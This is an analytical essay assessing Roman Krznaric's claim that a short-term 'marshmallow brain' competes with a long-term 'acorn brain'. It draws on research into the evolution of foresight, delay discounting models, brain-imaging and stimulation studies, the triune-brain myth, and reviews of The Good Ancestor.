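Krznaric credits the "grandmother effect" to anthropologists and evolutionary biologists, whom he doesn't name in the essay. They have found that young children are more likely to survive when a grandmother, especially their mother's mother, is around to help. He infers that living among several generations gave people time horizons and a sense of responsibility that reach two generations back and two forward. The survival figures don't show this, because a grandmother who feeds a hungry toddler is meeting an immediate need, and evolution could favour her help even if she never thought about the toddler's own grandchildren.

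Krznaric also explains foresight by cooperation, quoting Seligman, who asks how people could coordinate without reliable expectations of what others will do. People help each other more readily when they expect to need help themselves one day. Thom and colleagues discuss a related proposal by Pascal Boyer, who thinks that imagining the future evolved partly to make people take seriously the long-term consequences of antisocial acts such as stealing. Consistent with this, experimenters have found that people become more patient about money after imagining a coming social event, such as a friend's wedding. These experiments show one use of foresight today, but its role in human evolution is an inference. The cooperation explanation also fits Krznaric's larger purpose badly, because people born in 2150 can't return favours to people alive now.

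Krznaric's last explanation comes from Sander van der Leeuw, a historian of technology, and draws on evidence from stone tools. Early toolmakers used stones with natural points and edges, later ones struck flakes off them, and later still they shaped stones in three dimensions. Making a complex tool does seem to require a sequence of steps with the result in mind. Van der Leeuw concludes that people developed the capacity to plan such sequences as their brains grew. Krznaric then extends the argument to crop rotation and the pyramids. This is its weakest step, because someone shaping a stone sees the result the same day. New Caledonian crows also make tools, so the ability to make tools isn't enough to explain projects like the pyramids.

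The four explanations are compatible, and each could be partly true. However, they mostly concern journeys, meals, favours and tools that benefited planners within their own lifetimes, and only the one about grandmothers comes close to explaining concern for later generations.

### How far ahead people look

Krznaric's remark that for most people the future "goes dark" after 15 to 20 years almost certainly comes from a survey by Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006), who use the same image in *Cognitive representations of the future*. Tonn and Conrad (2007), in *Thinking About the Future*, explain that they emailed a link to their contacts and to mailing lists and asked people to pass it on. Between January and April 2004, 572 people from 24 countries completed the survey. Three-quarters were from the United States, and almost 45% had a postgraduate degree. The researchers warn that they can't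 use such a sample to say what share of any population holds a view, so Krznaric's "most people" goes further than the survey supports.

The survey asked how clearly respondents could imagine the future over ten periods, from up to a year ahead to more than a thousand years ahead. They could imagine it clearly up to two to five years ahead, and much less clearly from around ten to twenty years. The word "future" made them think of a time about 15 years away on average, and half gave ten years or less.

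Yet the same people wanted humanity to plan actively for most periods out to more than a century ahead. Supporting a plan in a survey requires no sacrifice, but the answers show that people can think a period matters even when they can't picture it. Being unable to picture it therefore doesn't by itself explain why societies neglect it.

Other surveys suggest that most everyday thinking about the future concerns the near term. The Institute for the Future, an American research organisation, polled more than 2,800 US adults and found that over half rarely or never thought about their lives 30 years ahead. More than a quarter rarely or never thought even five years ahead.

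How far ahead people think may also depend on the subject. In *Does episodic future thinking differ when considering the future*, Milfont, Cuttance-Dunne and Ellis randomly assigned 212 American adults in 2024 to think about the future in general, the future of the natural environment or the future of the work environment. People typically thought between one and five years ahead, but those asked about nature were more likely to think at least ten years ahead. If changing the topic can extend people's horizon, then their usual horizon depends partly on what they have on their minds, which is encouraging for Krznaric.

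### A pension, a grandchild and an oak

Saving for a pension benefits the saver, saving for a granddaughter's education benefits someone the saver knows and loves, and planting an oak benefits strangers who don't yet exist.

Most of the evidence is about planning for one's own future, as with a pension. Fellows and Farah asked patients about their own lives, and say it would be interesting to know whether the same deficit affects thinking about other people's futures. The patients in the hippocampus study imagined themselves in each scene, and the jays hid food for their own use in the afternoon. The research on grandmothers concerns help for known descendants, but mostly for children who are already alive.

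Fewer experiments have studied concern for people further off in time. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* reports that people feel less distress about someone's suffering when it lies in the future, even though they believe the pain will be just as bad. They also gave less to a charity focused on the future than to one of the same type focused on the present. These people could evidently imagine the future well enough to judge how much it would hurt, so people who are better at planning might still feel less distress about future suffering.

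The gap narrowed when the researchers prompted people to imagine the future suffering more vividly. That gives some support to Krznaric's exercise of picturing a child's 90th birthday, which also uses vivid detail to make a distant person feel closer. But his participants start with a child they already love, which they can't do when they imagine a stranger in the distant future.

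## Whether two parts of the brain compete, and what critics say

Krznaric's third premise is that foresight has to struggle against the desire for immediate reward. Researchers study this conflict through delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it, which animals also show. In people it looks like a struggle because they often plan to be patient and then change their minds.

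### A formula for changing one's mind

Economists have a simple formula for this. A reward of size *A* is worth *A* if it arrives today. If it arrives after *t* days, its value today is

*V* = *A* × β × δ^*t*

β and δ normally lie between 0 and 1. δ reduces the value a little more for each extra day of waiting, while β reduces it by a fixed share as soon as there is any wait.

Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is 0.99 per day, and someone can have 10 pounds today or 11 tomorrow. The 11 pounds are worth 11 × 0.7 × 0.99, or 7.62, so the person takes the 10. If both offers are delayed by a year, to 10 pounds in 365 days or 11 in 366, β reduces both sums by the same share and so doesn't affect the choice. The 10 pounds are worth about 18 pence today and the 11 about 19 pence, so the person would rather wait for the 11. But when the year is up, the choice is again between 10 pounds today and 11 tomorrow,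 and the person takes the 10. If β were 1, they would wait both times.

(A δ of 0.99 per day is far too steep for most real people, but it keeps the sums simple.)

This person resembles Krznaric's planner who gives in to the marshmallow. But a single formula produces the change of mind, so that change alone doesn't show that two parts of the brain are competing.

The formula also suggests that the pull of the present matters less for distant generations than Krznaric's account implies. With a higher δ of 0.97 per year and β at 0.7, a benefit of 100 pounds that arrives in a century is worth 3.33 pounds today. Raising β to 1, which removes the special pull of the present, increases that only to 4.76 pounds, while raising δ to 0.99 and leaving β at 0.7 increases it to 25.62 pounds. Someone who felt no special pull of the present could therefore still neglect the next century through steady discounting,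 which Krznaric objects to in government appraisals.

### One system or two?

In 2004 Samuel McClure and three colleagues linked β and δ to different parts of the brain. According to *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, theirs was the first brain-imaging study of choices between earlier and later rewards. People in a scanner chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger one later, with delays of up to six weeks. When one of the sums was available immediately, activity rose in areas that included the ventral striatum, a central part of the reward system, and the medial prefrontal cortex, near the midline. Areas on the outer side of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal lobe, further back, were active whatever the delay, and relatively more active when people chose the later sum.

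McClure's team concluded that an impatient "β" system competes with a more patient "δ" system. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* calls this a "dual-system neural architecture". This model is the closest neuroscience has come to Krznaric's marshmallow and acorn brains.

However, people usually value an immediate reward more than the same reward later, so an area that responded to value of any kind would also respond more to immediate rewards. To test this possibility, Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher in 2007 asked ten people to choose between 20 dollars now and a larger amount after a delay of up to six months. They used the choices to estimate how quickly a reward lost value for each person as the delay grew. If the supposed β areas responded only to immediate rewards, their activity should have fallen faster than that value, but it fell at the same rate. Kable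 and Glimcher concluded that one system values both immediate and delayed rewards.

Later research mostly supports the critics. *Separate Neural Networks for Gains and Losses in Intertemporal Choice* also found that reward areas respond to both immediate and delayed rewards. The review *Frontal Dysfunctions of Impulse Control* concludes that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex seems to adjust value signals in other areas rather than assign value itself.

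McClure's team may still have been right that immediacy is special. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards without choosing between them. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala did not differ between rewards in 10 days and rewards in 100, and people responded faster to immediate rewards than to either. That fits β, which is the same for all delays. But people may have ignored the difference between the two delays because they had no choice to make.

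Economides, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2015), in *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, designed a task in which an action's immediate value differed from its long-run value. They found a signal for the immediate value in the anterior caudate, part of the striatum, and a separate signal for the long-run value in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. So there may be two signals after all, but the long-run one was in an area that McClure's team had linked to impatience, not in the dorsolateral area where Krznaric puts the acorn brain.

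*Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* pooled results from many experiments. Choosing the smaller, earlier reward consistently activated a network that largely overlapped with the one tracking how much people valued rewards. No area was consistently active when people chose the larger, later reward. Pooling can miss an area if the studies are few or very different, but a distinct acorn brain ought to have shown up in these results.

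### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

Scans show that an area is active during a choice, but not whether the choice depends on it. Bernd Figner and colleagues (2010) used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. People chose immediate rewards more often when the left side was disrupted, but not when the right side was. The pulses did not change how attractive people found the rewards, or how they chose between two delayed rewards.

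People whose left lateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted still saw the appeal of the later reward but were less able to hold out for it, which is good evidence for a struggle of some kind. This doesn't suggest that long-term thinking happens in that area, though, because the disruption didn't change how people chose between two future rewards.

Hare, Hakimi and Rangel (2014), in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, found that part of the left dorsolateral cortex was more active when people chose a delayed reward, even after allowing for how much they valued it. The researchers think this area influences the value signal in the ventromedial cortex. People tend to be more patient when larger sums are at stake, and *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect* reports that disrupting the dorsolateral cortex weakened this tendency.

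*Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* reports an experiment in which researchers applied a weak alternating current to the same area. The stimulation changed how people imagined themselves at other times and how well they remembered to carry out intentions, but it had no effect on their delay discounting, a measure of patience. Krznaric treats foresight and patience as one ability, but in this experiment the stimulation altered foresight without changing patience.

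Patience also depends on parts of the brain outside the frontal lobes. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* found that disrupting an area towards the back of the brain also made people less willing to wait, apparently because they focused less on their own future. That area is better known for helping people take someone else's point of view.

The children from the Stanford marshmallow experiments also provide some evidence. B. J. Casey and colleagues (2011) tested 59 of them in their forties, choosing people who had been consistently good or consistently poor at self-control. The participants had to press a button for one facial expression and hold back for another. Those who had been poor at waiting found it harder to hold back from happy faces, a result that *Neural Basis of Brain Dysfunction Produced by Early Sleep Problems* connects to Mischel's hot system.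 Casey's team scanned 26 of the participants. When holding back from happy faces, those who had been poor at waiting had more activity in the ventral striatum, while those who had been good at it had more in the right inferior frontal gyrus, which is below the dorsolateral cortex.

It is striking that children's behavior during a few minutes in nursery school had any connection with their brain scans 40 years later. But the scanned group was very small. The scans are also evidence about restraint rather than how far ahead people think, because holding back from pressing a button involves no future reward.

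So part of Krznaric's third premise holds up. People do feel torn between rewards now and rewards later, and the lateral prefrontal cortex helps them choose the later one. But the reward areas also respond to future rewards, and the prefrontal cortex seems to work partly by changing how those areas respond. That is more like one process with several parts than two brains with different time horizons. *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* says there is "no agreement" on what each area contributes.

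### Did the brain evolve in layers?

Krznaric also gives the two brains different ages. Biologists who study brain evolution reject the popular idea that evolution adds new parts to the brain on top of old ones. In a 2020 paper, Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen criticised their colleagues in psychology for repeating it. Salon's *No, you don't have a "lizard brain"* (2020) gives the paper's title as "Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside". The three researchers were not writing about Krznaric.

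The best-known version of the idea comes from the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean. In 1959 he proposed that humans have a reptile brain for instincts, a mammal brain for emotions, which he called the limbic system, and a newer brain for language and reason. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the theory famous in *The Dragons of Eden*. *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, explains that the theory is wrong because reptiles also have a limbic system, and every mammal has the supposedly human third brain, which is a modified version of something reptiles have. Evolution mostly changes existing parts, as when it lengthened a snout into the elephant's trunk, rather than adding new ones on top.

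Krznaric describes two brains, not three, and doesn't mention MacLean in his essay. His account is closer to an older picture that the McGill article also describes, in which one brain makes us want a second bowl of ice cream and the other lets us remember that the stomach is only so big. But he does say that a new part with new abilities joined an old one, and that we can date both.

Neither date is accurate as the age of a brain part. The striatum belongs to the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures, and Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* notes that the earliest jawed fish already had them. Those fish lived more than 400 million years ago, so a central part of the reward system is at least five times as old as Krznaric's marshmallow brain. Two million years is also too recent for the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, because monkeys have one too, and their ancestors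 separated from ours more than 20 million years ago.

A defender of Krznaric can still say that something important happened about two million years ago. According to Scientific American's *Why We Need to Study the Brain's Evolution*, fossil skulls show that the brain tripled in size over human evolution. The growth began about two million years ago and was fastest between 800,000 and 200,000 years ago. The prefrontal cortex grew too, although researchers disagree about whether it grew more than expected for a brain this large. Skulls preserve a brain's size and rough shape but not what its parts could do, so they can't show when people began to plan far ahead.

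The defender can also distinguish the reward system from the cortex without saying that one was added to the other. One researcher interviewed by The Debrief says the limbic system and the neocortex, the layered outer part of a mammal's brain, are wired differently.

Krznaric could therefore say that an old part of the brain grew and changed during the last two million years, and that this helped people plan ahead. This would weaken his argument very little, but he would have to drop the hint that the marshmallow brain is stronger because it is older, since both parts are ancient and both have kept evolving. That leaves his other explanation, that people are more used to thinking short-term.

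### What reviewers of the book objected to

None of these arguments appears in the reviews of *The Good Ancestor* covered here. The reviewers mostly accept the brain science or do not discuss it.

In *Book Review*, written for the British general practice site BJGP Life, freelance writer Jones (2020) agrees that "our short-term psychology" dominates culture and institutions. He calls Krznaric's book excellent but worries that its readers will mainly be people who already think long-term. He thinks its ideas about caring for future generations matter most, because "if people just don't care, we're doomed".

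The management scholar Richard Logan is just as positive. In *Book review* (2022), he calls the marshmallow and the acorn a metaphor, but he also says that "our brains are wired" for both kinds of thinking and ends by urging readers to switch off the marshmallow brain. Taken literally, this advice would be harmful, as Berridge's experiments with dopamine-deprived rats show.

van Marle (2022), in *Reflections on The Good Ancestor*, reports the neuroscience without comment. A professor of public law in South Africa, she objects to the book's style, which she finds too much like a self-help manual for a work that calls for deeper thinking. Sivers had a simpler complaint. He loved the subject but gave the book two out of ten because he had to dig its ideas out from under so many obvious sentences.

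The sharpest political criticism comes from the essayist Phil Christman, who complains in *On Being a Good Ancestor* (2022) that Krznaric writes as though "we" are ruining the earth. Christman thinks he should say that the owners of capital have built an economy in which people who work for a living can't eat unless they help do the damage. The same objection applies to the marshmallow brain, although Christman doesn't say so. A worker who takes a job on an oil rig to pay this month's rent may understand the consequences for the next century perfectly well. Krznaric does blame speculative capitalism and corporate funders, but an explanation based on a brain everyone shares makes it easy to forget that some people have more choice than others.

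The journalist Richard Fisher offers a different explanation in *The Long View* (2023). He thinks short-termism is not innate, and points to communities outside the modern West that take much longer views. He traces the West's short horizons to influences such as quarterly business targets, elections and the news. His explanation isn't entirely cultural, since he also discusses psychological habits, such as the way distant events seem less real than near ones. But he can explain differences between societies without a part of the brain that keeps everyone focused on the present. The institutional causes Krznaric lists would fit Fisher's account just as well as his own.

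### The image and the story

The best defence of the two brains is that Krznaric uses them to teach. In *The Best Books for Long-Term Thinking*, Henderson's interview for the website Five Books, he refers to "what I like to think of as the 'acorn brain'", which sounds more like a nickname than an anatomical claim. He also compares thinking short and long with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's thinking "fast and slow", as van Marle notes. Kahneman called his two systems fictional characters and said that neither had a home in any one part of the brain. Krznaric could have said the same of his two brains, but in the Five Books interview he places the acorn brain in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and says "we've got to learn how to switch this thing on".

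The McGill article accepts that a therapist might use the image of a lizard brain to help a patient understand an impulse, but warns that doing so perpetuates a myth. The marshmallow and the acorn could be useful in the same way, and they would be just as memorable without the dates.

Krznaric told Henderson that over the past 30 years people have come to see human nature as cooperative and empathic as well as selfish. He also wants people to believe in the acorn brain so that they see their ability to think ahead differently. His evidence that ideas about human nature affect behaviour comes from the studies of economics students.

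Comparing older students with first-years proves little by itself, because selfish people may be more likely to study economics or to stay on the course. Researchers have since tried to separate the two explanations, with mixed results:

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ifcher and Zarghamee | Gave randomly chosen people a short economics lesson | More self-interested behaviour |
| Girardi, in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* | Studied students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, including four intermediate economics courses | No significant effect on preferences or policy views |
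| Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?* | Followed more than 900 business and economics students and a comparison group | Students became less prosocial, especially younger ones |
| Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025), in *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?* | Compared first-term and final-term students in business and social work | Signs of both selection and education among business students |

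Ifcher and Zarghamee ran the cleanest test because they assigned the lesson at random, but they measured behaviour soon afterwards, and the effect may not last. Sundemo and Löfgren followed students for longer, though a business degree also brings new friends, career plans and perhaps an interest in the stock market. Together, the studies make Krznaric's claim plausible but not certain. To test it for foresight, someone would have to teach one group about the acorn brain and another about something else, then see which group did more for the future.

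Such an experiment might not turn out as he hopes. If the stories people hear about themselves shape how they act, hearing that the marshmallow brain is "more dominant", as Krznaric said on the FUTURES Podcast, could make them less inclined to plan.
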